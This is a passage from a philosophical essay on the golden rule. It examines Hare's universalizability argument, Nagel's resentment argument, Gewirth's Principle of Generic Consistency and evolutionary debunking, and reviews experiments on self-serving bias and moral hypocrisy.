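Alasdair MacIntyre attacked line 2 in a 1957 paper, "What Morality Is Not", replying to Hare's earlier work. Lemasters goes through MacIntyre's examples. One comes from Sartre, whose pupil had to choose during the Second World War between leaving France to fight under de Gaulle and staying at home to look after his mother. The pupil might decide that he ought to go, yet accept that someone else in the same position could stay without blame. A pacifist might say, "I ought to take no part in war, but I can't condemn responsible people who do." Captain Oates walked out into an Antarctic blizzard to give his companions a better chance of survival, which was heroic because it was more than anyone could demand.

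MacIntyre concludes that Hare has described one kind of morality and mistaken it for all of morality. He thinks that applying one standard to everybody is a liberal political ideal, and that Hare has written it into the definition of "moral". We may blame someone who is morally inconsistent, but we don't find what they say meaningless.

The best reply begins with why Hare believed in universalizability. *Form and Substance in R.M. Hare's Utilitarianism* (Coetzee, 1992) discusses Hare's example of two paintings, one a replica of the other. You can say that they are exactly alike except that one is signed, but not that they are exactly alike except that one is good, because whatever makes it good must also be true of the other. Hare holds that right and wrong work the same way. Lemasters thinks that MacIntyre never engages with this point and that MacIntyre's objections therefore fail.

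The examples partly succeed, because MacIntyre is probably right about language. The pupil, the pacifist and Oates are all intelligible, and it is hard to believe that each of them has misunderstood the word "ought". But none of them claims a freedom that he denies to others. The pupil allows other people at least as much freedom as he takes, and the other two ask more of themselves than of anybody else. B, however, wants to do to A what he won't let C do to him. Allowing for heroes and people of conscience therefore doesn't justify B.

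In "The Triviality of Universalizability" (1968), Don Locke objected that line 2 has almost no content. He read it as claiming only that cases are alike unless they are different. Nimrod Q. Poindexter could meet this requirement by saying that he should rule because people called Nimrod Q. Poindexter ought to rule. If Hare replies that a name isn't a morally relevant reason, Locke argues, he is adding a moral opinion of his own, since logic requires only that Poindexter give some reason. Believers in the divine right of kings can also give a reason for their principle, even though it favours one man.

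Locke is right about line 2 on its own. Hare himself said that it is easy to find a universal principle to support a scandalous view, but he thought it was hard to go on holding the principle when the roles are reversed. Poindexter must agree to obey a stranger called Nimrod Q. Poindexter in a world where his own name is Obadiah, and presumably he won't. So the argument gets most of its force from line 5, which states a nontrivial fact about what B himself is unwilling to accept.

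### Grasping what the other person wants

In *Moral Thinking* (1981), Hare tried to deal with the fanatic and to reach a much stronger conclusion. According to Coetzee, the most dramatic change was a new thesis about knowledge. Hare now claims that if I fully know what you want in your situation, I must acquire an equally strong want about what should happen to me if I were in your situation and had your wants. Rabinowicz (2009), in *Preference Utilitarianism by Way of Preference Change?*, calls this Conditional Reflection, a name borrowed from the philosopher Allan Gibbard.

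In Hare's 1963 version of the test, B consulted only the inclinations he already had. In his later version, B must also take on A's inclinations at full strength. Likewise, the Nazi can no longer consult only his ideal when he imagines himself as a Jew. If he understands how strongly the victim wants not to die, he will come to want just as strongly not to die if he is in that position. Hare treats the Nazi's ideal as one more preference to weigh against this one, and thinks it would be a kind of egoism for the Nazi to let his ideal prevail over stronger preferences merely because it is his. The ideal would still prevail if it outweighed all the opposing preferences combined, but Hare thought that very improbable.

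Hare's own example is much tamer. He wants to park his car, a bicycle is in the way, and its owner would rather he left it alone. Suppose that the driver's preference for moving it has a strength of +4 and the owner's preference against has a strength of −3. (The numbers are invented, and Hare simply assumed that we can compare the strength of different people's preferences.)

The driver has a preference of +4 for moving the bicycle in the actual case. When he thinks about the reversed case, in which he owns the bicycle and has the owner's feelings about it, he acquires a preference of −3 about moving it in that case. To say what ought to happen, he must prescribe the same thing for both cases. He prescribes moving the bicycle because the +4 outweighs the −3. If the owner's aversion had been −6, he would have had to prescribe leaving it. The owner can reason the same way from the other side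 and will reach the same answer.

Hare compares this with a man who owns both the car and the bicycle. The man would move the bicycle, because moving it is a slight nuisance and being unable to park is a greater one. When the driver imagines himself in the bicycle owner's position, the conflict between two people becomes a conflict between two of his own preferences, which he can settle like any other. Hare thought that the same reasoning works for any number of people and leads to preference utilitarianism, which counts everyone's preferences in proportion to their strength. He also thought that "archangels", his name for ideal reasoners who make no mistakes and have no bias towards themselves, would never disagree about what anyone ought to do.

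### Must I share a preference that I understand?

The 1981 argument depends entirely on the principle about grasping preferences, and there are good counterexamples to it. In Rabinowicz's example, I can know that I would want to cause pain if I were a sadist, without now wanting to cause pain in that event. If anything, I hope that somebody would stop me. In a more ordinary case, Ruth, the nurse, may understand perfectly well that in Martin's state she would beg not to hear the figures, and still say now that a nurse should tell her.

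Rabinowicz suggests qualifying the principle, and perhaps treating it as a requirement of rationality. Hare wanted it to be true by definition. He held that the word "I" is partly prescriptive, so that thinking of someone as *me* already means partly taking his side. Sobel, in *‘Objective Prescriptions’, A Possible ‘Patch’ for Universal Prescriptivism*, criticizes this claim and Hare's corresponding claim about "ought". The criticism seems right, because Ruth hasn't misunderstood the word "I" when she overrules her frightened self.

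The philosopher Zeno Vendler doubted that there is any situation in which I am you. He argued that although the word "I" picks out whoever is speaking, it doesn't follow that it names a bare subject that could take on any role. Hare insisted that "I might be Napoleon" is true, and that a world in which he was Napoleon would be different from ours, though the same general description would fit both. He added that one could consider being a stove, a mountain or a tree, but there would be no point, since nobody can care what happens to him once he is a stove.

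The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on Hare suggests a weaker version of his argument, in which I imagine what it was like to be Napoleon without supposing that I am him. This may be enough to give me mixed feelings about Waterloo, but Hare wants to show that logic requires me to give weight to Napoleon's wishes, because in one possible case those wishes are mine. If no such case exists, only sympathy remains, and a cold person can decline to feel it. Coetzee similarly argues that the wants the decision-maker must call his own aren't properly his, which leaves him without a motive.

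Flores's puzzle about *Being John Malkovich* is much the same, but it is a stronger objection to Hare's argument than to Gensler's, which needs only a present attitude towards an imagined case. Locke also used the point against the debtor argument, objecting that a white South African can't really put himself in a black South African's position. But in that argument B only has to say whether he accepts that C should jail him, which he can do without becoming A.

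### From the bicycle to utilitarianism

Even if Hare is right about "I" and the driver does acquire the owner's preference, the argument has a further gap, which Rabinowicz calls the No-Conflict Problem. When one man owns both the car and the bicycle, his two preferences conflict because they concern the same event. The driver, however, wants the bicycle moved in the actual case and left alone in an imaginary case in which he is somebody else, so he can move it today without frustrating either preference.

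Vendler's objection would help here. If the reversed case is only the actual case seen from the other side, both preferences concern the same bicycle and they do conflict. Rabinowicz thinks this creates another, potentially more serious difficulty. It seems that the driver would then have to want the actual bicycle left alone simply because he knows that its owner does, but people often know what strangers want without coming to want it themselves.

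Hare closes the gap by requiring one prescription for every case. The driver extends his +4 to the reversed case, where it outweighs the −3. With two people this always gives the utilitarian answer. Suppose, though, that the bicycle has two owners, with aversions of −3 and −2. (Rabinowicz uses these strengths for a lecturer who would rather cycle to work than drive, while two students wait for him.) The total is 4 − 3 − 2 = −1, so a utilitarian would leave the bicycle alone. But the driver weighs his +4 against only the −3 in the case where he is the first owner, and against only the −2 in the case where he is the second. He moves the bicycle because his preference is stronger in each case and the two owners' aversions are never added together.

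Philosophers have proposed several repairs. Ingmar Persson suggested that the driver pretend he is equally likely to be any of the three people, a device the economist John Harsanyi made famous, but Hare wanted no pretence in moral reasoning. Rabinowicz and Bertil Strömberg suggested that the driver change his preferences as little as possible. He starts with (+4, −3, −2) and needs a single value for all three cases, so he should choose the value closest to those three. If we measure closeness in the ordinary geometrical way, by squaring the differences, that value is the average, −1/3, and he leaves the bicycle alone, as a utilitarian would.

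But there are other ways to measure closeness. If we add up the differences without squaring them, the closest value is the middle one of the three. The choice of measure often doesn't change the verdict, but suppose the driver's preference is +6 and the owners' are −1 and −2. The average is then +1, so he should move the bicycle, while the middle value is −1, so he shouldn't. Averaging gives utilitarianism, and taking the middle value gives something like majority voting. Rabinowicz admits that he can't explain why the squared measure should be the one that yields the utilitarian result, and the meaning of "ought" doesn't determine which measure to use.

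His alternative, which Daniel Elstein suggested to him, is to extend all three preferences to every case at once, treating each as one consideration among others, and add them up. This does give −1, but it assumes that each preference counts in proportion to its strength, which an opponent of utilitarianism denies.

Gale makes the same objection more generally. Universalizability requires us to treat like cases alike, but it doesn't require us to give everyone's preferences equal weight. For example, a rule could count the preferences of the worse-off person double. If the single owner in the first example is poorer than the driver, his −3 becomes −6 and the bicycle stays. The driver can apply this rule to every similar case, whether he is the richer or the poorer party, so the rule is universalizable. Gale's own example is maximin, the principle associated with John Rawls that gives priority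 to the worst off. She also uses Hare's example of the fanatic against him. Hare agreed that the Nazi's prescription is universal, but it doesn't give Jews equal weight.

Hare could answer that equal weight comes from the principle about grasping preferences, since the wants I acquire in grasping yours are as strong as yours. But that principle is the weakest part of the argument, and even if it were sound, it wouldn't settle which preferences I have to take on. Many people have strong views about what their neighbours eat or whom they sleep with. If understanding those views obliges me to count them, a couple's private life could be wrong because their neighbours disapprove strongly enough. Hare called this question unfinished business and was inclined to count every preference.

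### The part that survives

Hare's 1963 argument doesn't need the claims about meaning, but it must rely on what B would object to instead of what B wants.

1. B claims that he is justified in jailing A.
2. If he is, some general features of the case justify him.
3. B would object to C jailing him in a case with the same features, and would think that C had wronged him.
4. So B must drop the claim or the objection, or find a difference that he would accept if C cited it against him.

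This version works for "I may" as well as for "I ought", which closes the largest gap in the original. It also gives the right result for the speeding driver, who doesn't want the fine but doesn't think anyone has wronged him. It requires only an opinion about a case in which somebody jails B, not a possible world in which B is A. MacIntyre's heroes can accept it, since they aren't exempting themselves from anything.

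Hare's argument does not work against the fanatic, or against someone who makes no moral claims. But the second person must avoid moral claims even about how others treat him. If he is angry with C for jailing him, and not just unhappy, he has made a moral claim and faces B's question again. Few people can avoid such claims when they are the ones being jailed.

We have to give up the idea that moral language itself compels anybody. Hare once described moral argument in a way that fits this more modest conclusion. He had spent three and a half years as a prisoner of the Japanese and had worked on the railway from Siam into Burma. In an unpublished paper from 1949–50, which the Stanford Encyclopedia quotes, he imagines himself as an interpreter in a prison camp, trying to persuade the commander not to send sick men to work on the line. He asks the commander to picture what each course of action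 will bring about, and after that, Hare writes, "I can only leave him to choose".

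## Other grounds for the test, and the claim that evolution explains it away

Suppose a man fails the test. He admits that he would object if someone did the same to him, and that the only difference is that here he gains. Gensler can tell him that he is inconsistent, and Hare can tell him that he is misusing the word "ought", but he may not care about either.

Alan Gewirth (1912–2004), a philosopher at the University of Chicago, thought it was cheating to defend the test by saying that asking this question is simply what moral reasoning is. Gewirth (1972) explains in *Moral Rationality* that some philosophers build the test into what they call the moral point of view. On this view, an act is right only if the person doing it would accept it as the recipient. This man wouldn't accept it, so his act isn't right. The deduction is valid, but its first premise is what the man doubts. Nietzsche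 would also reject that premise, as would Callicles, who argues in one of Plato's dialogues that the strong deserve more than the weak, yet both had a morality. The premise therefore needs its own argument, which Thomas Nagel and Gewirth each tried to supply.

### Nagel on resentment

Nagel's simplest version comes from his introductory book *What Does It All Mean?*, in a chapter that Cahn (2024) reprints in the anthology *Exploring Ethics*. You are leaving a restaurant in a rainstorm with somebody else's umbrella, and a bystander asks how you would like it if someone did that to you. You could reply that you wouldn't like it at all, but luckily nobody is doing it to you. Nagel says this misses the point of the question. You don't like stubbing your toe on a rock either, but you don't resent the rock. You would resent an umbrella thief, and Nagel builds his argument on that difference:

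1. If someone took my umbrella like this, I would resent it.
2. In resenting it, I think that he had a reason not to take it.
3. The reason can't be just that I am the victim, because nothing makes me special among all the people he might have robbed.
4. So it is a reason for anyone not to do this to anyone.
5. So it is a reason for me not to take this umbrella.

Nagel's argument is harder to avoid than Hare's because it starts from resentment. Someone can stop saying "ought" fairly easily, but he will probably go on resenting people who rob him. Its conclusion is also more modest, since it gives you only a reason not to steal, which other reasons can outweigh. Nagel accepts that a selfish person may see the reason and steal anyway. But he then adds that you shouldn't steal the umbrella and ought to feel guilty if you do, which is more than he has shown. If you need the umbrella to get a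 feverish child to the car, you still have a reason not to take it, but the child's need may outweigh that reason.

The third step also rules out less than it seems to. In Nagel's example, you think indignantly of the hard-earned money you spent on the umbrella and of your foresight in reading the weather report. These are general features, but not every owner has them. A thief could agree never to rob prudent people who paid for their umbrellas, and still steal one that its owner got free at a conference. We would then have to ask whether he would resent losing a free umbrella, and presumably he would. Nagel's argument directly rules out the excuse "but it's me", but any other excuse has to be tested separately.

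Nagel had given the idea a deeper basis in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970). In a passage that *The Golden Rule as It Ought to Be* quotes, he says that to recognize others fully as persons I have to see myself as one "impersonally specifiable inhabitant of the world" among others like me. I can describe the scene in the restaurant without mentioning which person is me, by saying that one customer is about to walk off with another's umbrella. If I think there is a reason against this when I take myself to be the owner, I should still think so on learning that I am the thief, because the owner's loss is the same.

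An egoist has a good answer to this, which is that each person has a reason to protect his own umbrella and no reason to protect anyone else's. That principle is general, and he can accept it before he knows which customer he is. So seeing yourself as one person among many doesn't commit you to caring about the others. To show that you should care about them, Nagel needs the claim that a loss gives *other people* a reason to prevent it, and the evidence for that claim is resentment.

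*The Golden Rule as It Ought to Be* tries to draw a stronger conclusion from Nagel's formula. It argues that nobody can exist as a person without identifying with others of the same kind, so people who break the rule damage their own personhood and become less real to themselves. This is hard to believe, because slave-owners seem to have had a firm sense of who they were, and they could get all the recognition they needed from one another.

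### The egoist who resents nothing

Nagel acknowledges that someone could escape his argument by saying that he would dislike having his umbrella stolen but wouldn't think the thief had any reason to consider his feelings. Nagel doubts that many people could say this honestly.

James Rachels, whose essay on egoism comes next in Cahn's anthology, shows that such a person needn't contradict himself. The usual refutation is that an egoist must advise Peter to pursue his own interests even if this destroys Paul, and advise Paul to do the same to Peter. Rachels answers that the egoist needn't give this advice. The egoist wants his own interests to do as well as possible, and they would do best if everyone else were an altruist. So he recommends altruism to Peter and Paul and doesn't tell them how he makes his own decisions.

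If someone steals this egoist's umbrella, he may call the police, and he may even appeal to justice if that helps him get it back. But he doesn't believe that the thief has wronged him. He would prefer to avoid the reversed case, but he doesn't object to it in Gensler's sense of the word, so he passes the test and Nagel's argument doesn't work against him.

This position is hard to hold, because the egoist has to take the same view when a friend betrays him or a doctor lies to him. Far more people ignore morality when they wrong others but appeal to it when they are wronged, and Nagel's argument does work against them. A subtler opponent admits that he would be furious if he were the victim, but calls this mere temper, like a driver's rage at being overtaken. He can fairly say this if he still treats his anger as mere temper when someone actually wrongs him, and doesn't demand an apology.

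### Gewirth on what an agent has to claim

Gewirth wanted an argument that nobody could escape by having unusual feelings. In "The Golden Rule Rationalized" (1978), he replaced what I happen to want from others with what I must claim as a right in order to act at all. The full argument is in his book *Reason and Morality*, published the same year. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)* sets it out roughly like this:

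1. I act for a purpose, so I regard that purpose as good, at least in the sense of worth achieving. (A burglar regards burglary as good in this sense.)
2. Whatever my purpose is, I need freedom and well-being to achieve it, so I must have them.
3. So other people should not interfere with my having them.
4. So I have rights to freedom and well-being.
5. My only ground for claiming these rights is that I am an agent with purposes. Every agent has the same ground, so all agents have these rights.

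Freedom here means controlling what you do by your own informed and unforced choice. Well-being has three levels. The basic level is life, health and what sustains them. The second is keeping what you already have, which theft, slander and broken promises threaten. The highest is what extends your abilities, such as education and self-esteem. Up to step 4 the rights are prudential, meaning that you claim them for the sake of your own purposes. They become moral at step 5, when you have to grant them to everybody. The resulting principle, which Gewirth calls the Principle of Generic Consistency, requires you to respect the freedom and well-being of the people your action affects as well as your own.

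If Gewirth's argument works, it deals with people who pass the ordinary test. Hare's Nazi passes because he sincerely accepts that he should die if he turns out to be Jewish. On Gewirth's argument, his acceptance is irrelevant. He can't pursue any purpose, including extermination, without being alive, so he must claim a right to life and grant it to others. Electra's taste for electric shocks is also irrelevant, because she must claim control over what happens to her, and her victims must claim it too.

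There isn't much role reversal left in this argument, though, because you no longer imagine being anybody else but work out what every agent needs. *The Golden Rule as It Ought to Be* objects that philosophers who improve the rule in this way have replaced it with an instruction to do what is objectively right and be perfectly rational about it. That description of the change is fair, but it doesn't count against the argument.

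The serious objection is to the step from what I must have to what other people should do. Gewirth defends this step in *Can Utilitarianism Justify Any Moral Rights?* by arguing that I would contradict myself if I denied having the rights. I would then have to deny that others ought to leave my freedom and well-being alone. It would follow that they may interfere, and so that it is permissible for me not to have freedom and well-being. But I have already said that I must have them.

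Whether this is a contradiction depends on the standard behind "must" and "may". Gewirth says it is the same for both: my own needs as an agent. Then I do have to deny that others may interfere, but I mean only that my needs rule it out. If I generalize this, I have to accept that every agent's needs rule out interference with him. The egoist can accept that too and still take the umbrella. For Gewirth's conclusion to follow, "others ought not to interfere" has to mean that *they* have a reason to hold back, and my needing something doesn't show that they do. Suppose two shipwrecked swimmers reach a plank that will support only one of them. Each needs it to survive, but neither has to think that the other ought to let go.

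The philosopher Martin Golding raised a related objection, that a prudent amoralist neither claims rights nor denies having them, because the word "rights" isn't in his vocabulary. Gewirth calls this a very acute point and accepts that it would be conclusive if an agent could do without all such concepts, but he argues that nobody can. In his view, if something threatens the amoralist's life and only one action will save him, he must think "I ought to do it". He must then think that he ought to be free to do it, and hence that others ought not to stop him. The first thought does seem unavoidable, but a swimmer can think "I ought to grab the plank" without thinking that the other man ought to let him, so the reply has the same gap as the original argument.

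David Enoch raises a different doubt, that a principle might have no authority over us even if every agent had to accept it. Beyleveld defends Gewirth's method against this. Gewirth himself held that what you are rationally justified in thinking you ought to do is whatever you logically must accept that you ought to do. That seems a good enough answer, since a thief who admits that he can't consistently reject a principle has few arguments left against it. But Gewirth hasn't got the thief to admit this. According to White's *If You Can Understand This Essay, Then You Have Moral Rights*, Gewirth's argument attracted a great deal of attention until about 2000 and very little since.

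### The argument from wide agreement

Other philosophers argue from the golden rule's history that if people in distant civilizations all arrived at it, perhaps they had noticed something true. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer give the most developed version of this argument, in work from 2012 and 2014 that Cofnas quotes at length. They use it to defend the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick's principle of universal benevolence, that we should impartially maximize the good of all sentient beings.

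1. A moral intuition is as reliable as it can be if careful reflection makes it seem self-evident, other careful thinkers reach it independently, and there is no plausible explanation of it as the product of evolution or of some other process that doesn't track the truth.
2. Universal benevolence seems self-evident on careful reflection, when we take what Sidgwick called "the point of view of the universe".
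3. Leading Jewish, Christian, Confucian, Hindu and Buddhist thinkers independently reached a similar principle, the golden rule, and regarded it as the essence of morality.
4. Evolution doesn't plausibly explain equal concern for complete strangers, and there is no other obvious explanation that bypasses the truth.
5. So universal benevolence is as reliable as an intuition can be, and the best explanation of it is our capacity to reason, which also explains higher mathematics.

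De Lazari-Radek and Singer admit that the traditional rules don't require universal benevolence, but say they do require impartiality. Derek Parfit and Michael Huemer also thought the golden rule has no good evolutionary explanation. Huemer contrasts it with beliefs about incest and family duties, which natural selection may well explain.

Cofnas rejects both the history and the claim that nothing else explains it. His argument runs:

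1. Only Christianity treats the golden rule as the essence of morality.
2. In none of the five traditions does the rule mean that everyone's good counts equally.
3. Moral teachers wanted people to cooperate. Some of them realized that they could encourage this by asking people to imagine themselves in someone else's shoes, which arouses empathy. Natural selection produced empathy, and not because it tracks moral truth.
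4. So the spread of the rule isn't independent agreement on anything like universal benevolence, and we can explain it without supposing that anyone perceived a moral truth.

Cofnas makes a good case for his first premise. Hillel did call his version of the golden rule the whole Torah, but a search of the classic rabbinic literature found 80 passages that rank something equal to all the Torah or all the commandments. Those passages cover fifteen different things, including the sabbath, circumcision and putting fringes on four-cornered garments. Hindu commentators hardly discuss the golden rule as a separate subject. The agreement among the five traditions is also less independent than listing them suggests, because Jesus was a Jewish teacher and the Buddha taught in the same part of India that produced much of early Hindu thought.

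The second premise is right about universal benevolence but too sweeping about impartiality. In Leviticus, the command to love your fellow follows a ban on grudges against "sons of your people", and most rabbinic commentators took "fellow" to mean a fellow Jew. Mencius called the philosopher Mozi a beast for teaching equal care for everyone, which he thought denied the special duties people owe their fathers. However, the Buddhist verses on violence appeal to the fear of death in all beings, and the Jain scriptures, which Cofnas doesn't discuss, forbid harming any living thing. Refusing to harm anyone demands much less than maximizing everyone's good, but it is still impartial.

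Cofnas accepts that a few thinkers reached impartial concern for all human beings, and attributes this to their theology. Mozi, in the fourth century BCE, reasoned that all people are equally Heaven's subjects. The Anglican philosopher George Berkeley argued in 1712 that an infinitely good God must intend the well-being of all people in all nations and ages, and that we are bound to do what God wants. Cofnas says the argument fails without God. But many people have worshipped gods who had favourites. Berkeley seems to have assumed that a perfectly good being would have none, and a natural explanation of his belief in God wouldn't explain that assumption.

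The third premise is plausible, but Cofnas offers no direct evidence of what the early teachers had in mind. Nagel had already considered the idea that "How would you like it?" works only by making the victim's suffering vivid and unpleasant to us. He asked why, in that case, we shouldn't just take a tranquillizer to quell the pity and carry on. Cofnas replies that some people feel no pity, and others do quiet their consciences with drink and drugs. That is a good reply to Nagel's claim that everyone is susceptible to the question to some degree, but it doesn't show that the tranquillizer answers the question. A thief who has drugged himself calm presumably still thinks that nobody should steal from him, and he still can't say what makes his victim different.

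### What follows if Cofnas is right

Debunking a belief means showing that its causes had nothing to do with its truth. We then lose our justification for holding the belief, though it could still be true. Cofnas thinks he has undermined only the claim that the golden rule is a moral truth independent of human nature. He allows that it may be true in some more down-to-earth sense, and he agrees with Gensler that it captures much of the spirit of morality.

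Defenders of the test would therefore have to stop citing its popularity as evidence for it, but they could still use it as a consistency check. If Tom condemns Ana's music and excuses his own, his two judgements conflict, no matter who taught him to compare them or why.

The evolutionary objection is a bigger threat to Nagel's argument, because that argument treats resentment as a sign that the thief has a reason to stop. If we evolved to feel resentment because it deterred thieves, the feeling may not be evidence that he has one. But the objection undermines my complaint against someone who steals my umbrella just as much as it undermines his complaint if I steal his. I could accept it and become the egoist who resents nothing, but I couldn't use it to dismiss his resentment and keep mine.

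### Can the test move a selfish person?

Someone who accepts that he has a reason to stop may still not feel like stopping. Tapper, in *What Is Wrong with the Golden Rule?*, argues that the golden rule can't help such a person. If I am selfish and keenly want others to treat me well, thinking about this wish only reminds me of what I want for myself. Tapper sees two ways to make me less selfish. You could convince me that selfishness damages my own happiness or that other people are worthier than I had supposed, but the golden rule does neither.

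Gensler says that following the rule benefits us because people mostly treat us as we treat them. Tapper answers that a moderately intelligent selfish person will notice the word "mostly" and be kind only to those who return kindness, which is reciprocity as exchange.

Parfit took the opposite view. He suggested that the rule may be "psychologically the most effective way" of making us more impartial and motivating us morally, because it requires us to imagine ourselves in other people's positions. Tapper replies that it doesn't require this and only tells me to consult my own wishes about how others should treat me. He is right about the literal form, since Tom can report that he hates noise at night without thinking about Ana. But the same-situation form does make him think about her, because to answer it he must find out when she has to get up and imagine lying awake in her bed.

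Tapper's further argument applies to both forms. Kind people usually see that someone needs help and then help, without first asking what they would want themselves. "I would want help" adds nothing to "anyone would want help", so asking about my own case looks pointless. For kind people it often is, but it may be more useful to someone who cares a little about others and either hasn't noticed what he is doing to them or has made an exception for himself. Imagining the victim's position may well not move Tapper's selfish person, who "only really cares about" himself. Most selfish people aren't like that, as Tapper partly concedes when he supposes that they think others worthy to some degree. Experiments would have to show whether imagining the other side changes how they behave, and Parfit wrote only that it "may".

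## How well the test exposes special pleading

People are most likely to learn from the test when they have made an exception for themselves, because they already accept the standard they are breaking. Suppose Owen has asked the council for a speed camera because drivers keep passing his house at 45 mph, where the limit is 30. He thinks these drivers are selfish. Yet he drives home at 45 down Mill Road, which has the same limit and similar houses, and excuses himself because he is in a hurry.

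1. Owen judges that he may do 45 on Mill Road tonight and that other people may not do 45 on his street.
2. Asked what the difference is, he says that he is late to collect his daughter from nursery.
3. If that is a good reason, it is a good reason for anyone, so any driver who is late for the nursery may do 45 in a 30 zone.
4. He imagines standing outside his house while a stranger who is late for the nursery comes past at 45.
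5. He finds that he would still be angry, and that the excuse wouldn't make him withdraw his request for a camera.
6. So he doesn't really think that being late for the nursery justifies 45. He can slow down, stop complaining or offer another reason.

An excuse has no downside for Owen as long as only he uses it. Once other people can use it too, he has to put up with the results, and he finds out whether he thinks the excuse is worth that. This check doesn't require knowing the right speed for Mill Road. A passenger who disagrees with Owen about speed limits could run it using only opinions Owen has already expressed.

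Owen might say that he is a better driver than most. Skill is a general feature, and it plausibly affects the risk. But drivers can only go by their own opinion of their skill, so in practice a rule exempting skilled drivers would let anyone speed who thinks he drives well. When Ola Svenson surveyed students for *Are We All Less Risky and More Skillful Than Our Fellow Drivers?* (1981), 93 per cent of the Americans placed themselves in the more skilful half, so Owen would be letting nearly everybody speed past his house.

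Some excuses pass the role-reversal test. Owen would speed if his passenger were having a heart attack, and he would accept a stranger speeding down his street for the same reason.

### Describing the case so that only one person fits it

A cleverer Owen could say that anyone may do 45 if he is driving a green estate car past three plane trees and a post box, at eight minutes to six on a Thursday, to fetch a four-year-old who can't eat eggs. This rule contains no names and no "I", so it is universal in form. But Owen will never meet another driver who fits it, so he gives up no more by accepting it than he would by saying "but it's me".

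Hare's reply to Poindexter applies here too, since we can ask Owen whether he would be fine with a stranger who matches every detail driving past his daughter at 45. But Owen can easily say yes, because that driver will never turn up, and nobody can check whether Owen means it.

Taking the details away one at a time works better. Would speeding still be all right if the car were blue? If Owen says yes, the colour is irrelevant. The plane trees, the post box and the eggs can be removed in the same way, leaving only a parent who is late for a small child, which is the excuse he has already rejected in other people. If he insists that the colour matters, he must agree to keep to the limit if he buys a blue car, and people will be able to see whether he does.

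Narrowness isn't a fault in itself. The heart attack exception might also be narrow, requiring a dying passenger, an empty road and no ambulance within reach. Unlike the post box, each of those details affects either the need or the danger, and Owen would judge a stranger differently if one of them were missing.

The role-reversal test can't expose people who use only good reasons but pick the ones that favor them. Suppose a brother and sister are dividing up the care of their mother. He earns less and thinks they should split the cost according to income. She has three children and thinks they should split the visits according to free time. Both considerations are relevant, and each sibling could sincerely accept the other using the same one if their positions were reversed. Neither notices that they would have stressed a different consideration in the other's place.

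### When both sides think they are being fair

Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein's *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (1997) describes experiments that they and their colleagues ran on disputes of this kind. Pairs of students read the same documents from a Texas lawsuit in which an injured motorcyclist sued a car driver for $100,000. One student played the motorcyclist and the other the driver. Before negotiating, each privately guessed what the judge would award, with a cash bonus for a close guess, and wrote down what they thought a fair settlement would be. On average, the motorcyclists' guesses were about $14,500 higher than the drivers', and their fair settlement figures were about $17,700 higher. The students were probably not bluffing, since the guesses were private and a biased one could lose them the bonus.

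In a later experiment with 94 pairs, some students learned their role before they read the documents and others afterwards. When they knew their roles from the start, the two sides' guesses differed by about $18,500, and 28 per cent of pairs failed to settle. When they learned their roles after reading, the guesses differed by about $6,900, and 6 per cent of pairs failed to settle. Much of the bias therefore seems to arise while people are taking in the facts, before they begin to argue. For the same reason, Owen would do better to decide which excuses count on a day when he isn't late and doesn't need one.

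The researchers also tried to remove the bias from people who already knew their side. Telling them about the bias didn't help, because they expected to find it in their opponent. Asking them to write the most convincing essay they could for the opponent's side didn't help either, and if anything the gap grew. Asking them to list the weaknesses in their own case cut the gap from about $21,800 to about $4,700, and the share of pairs who failed to settle from 35 per cent to 4 per cent.

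This is awkward for the role-reversal test, because writing the essay looks more like changing places than writing the list does. A possible explanation is that people who write the other side's case choose arguments they already know how to answer. But listing the weaknesses in your own case resembles one version of the test, in which you imagine somebody else giving you your own excuse and consider how you would reply. Owen could ask himself how he would answer a stranger who told him about the nursery, rather than imagine how the pedestrian feels. Babcock and Loewenstein didn't test this version, but their results suggest it is more promising.

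### Knowing better and doing it anyway

The students in the lawsuit didn't know they were biased, but in other experiments people seem to know they are treating somebody unfairly and do it anyway. *In a Very Different Voice* (Batson, 1997) reports three small studies in which 80 female undergraduates each divided two tasks, one with a reward and one dull, between themselves and another participant. In the first study, nobody mentioned morality, and 16 of the 20 women gave themselves the better task. Only one said afterwards that this was the moral thing to do.

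In the second study, the instructions suggested flipping a coin, and 10 of the 20 women did so. Nine of those ten gave themselves the better task. A fair coin would favor nine or more out of ten only about once in 93 tries, so some of the women almost certainly ignored the result or flipped again. They could have skipped the coin, as the other ten did, but flipping it seems to have let them feel fair while still taking the better task.

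A study of twenty people is very small, but the pattern held up when Batson's group looked for other explanations. In *Moral Hypocrisy*, Batson, Thompson and colleagues (1999) labelled the coin so that nobody could misremember which side meant what, and the results were still unfair. People who flip the coin and take the better task also rate their conduct as more moral than people who take it without flipping. *Moral hypocrisy: addressing some alternatives*, by Batson, Thompson and Chen, examined whether this was because some of the flippers had won honestly, and the data didn't support that explanation.

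A direct test of role reversal gave mixed results. In *As you would have them do unto you*, Batson, Lishner and colleagues asked people to imagine themselves in the other participant's place before they decided. With the usual two tasks, this did little to make their decisions fairer. Imagining the other person's *feelings* had more effect and led more people to simply give away the better task. In a second experiment, participants started with an assignment that gave them a large reward and the other person nothing, but could switch to one that gave both a moderate reward. Imagining themselves in the other's place significantly increased fair choices in this experiment.

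The difference makes some sense. When two people face the same pair of tasks, you learn only that the other person would like the better one, which you already knew because you would like it too. You learn more by imagining a trade of places when you have everything and she has nothing, because you don't already share her position. If that is right, the test should work best on people with an advantage they haven't thought about. Batson (2008), in *Moral masquerades*, nevertheless judges the effects of this kind of imagining to be limited.

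Batson thinks these people mostly want to appear moral without giving anything up. The philosopher Joshua May disagrees. In *Getting Less Cynical about Virtue* (2017), he points out that the participants believed nobody would know how they had made their choice, so someone who cared only about appearances would have had no reason to cheat on a coin flip in private. He also cites a study from Dan Ariely's research on cheating, in which people who could lie about how many of 20 maths problems they had solved claimed six on average, while people who couldn't lie solved four. Many people cheated a little but few cheated a lot, even when the payment went up. May thinks they cheat only as much as they can justify to themselves.

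May's reading is more hopeful for the test, since a person who needs an excuse has something to lose when the excuse fails. It also fits what happened when Batson's group used a mirror to make participants more self-aware. The coin flips then came out fair, apparently because the participants had to compare what they were doing with what they believed.

Measuring special pleading in the strict sense requires comparing someone's verdict on himself with his verdict on another person who does the same thing. None of these studies did that, but Piercarlo Valdesolo and David DeSteno did. In an experiment described in Live Science's *Why We're All Moral Hypocrites*, 85 per cent of 42 people turned down a computer's offer to assign two tasks at random, gave themselves the short one and thought this was fair. People who watched somebody else do this judged it more harshly. People kept busy memorizing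 numbers judged themselves as strictly as they judged others, which suggests that excusing yourself takes some mental effort.

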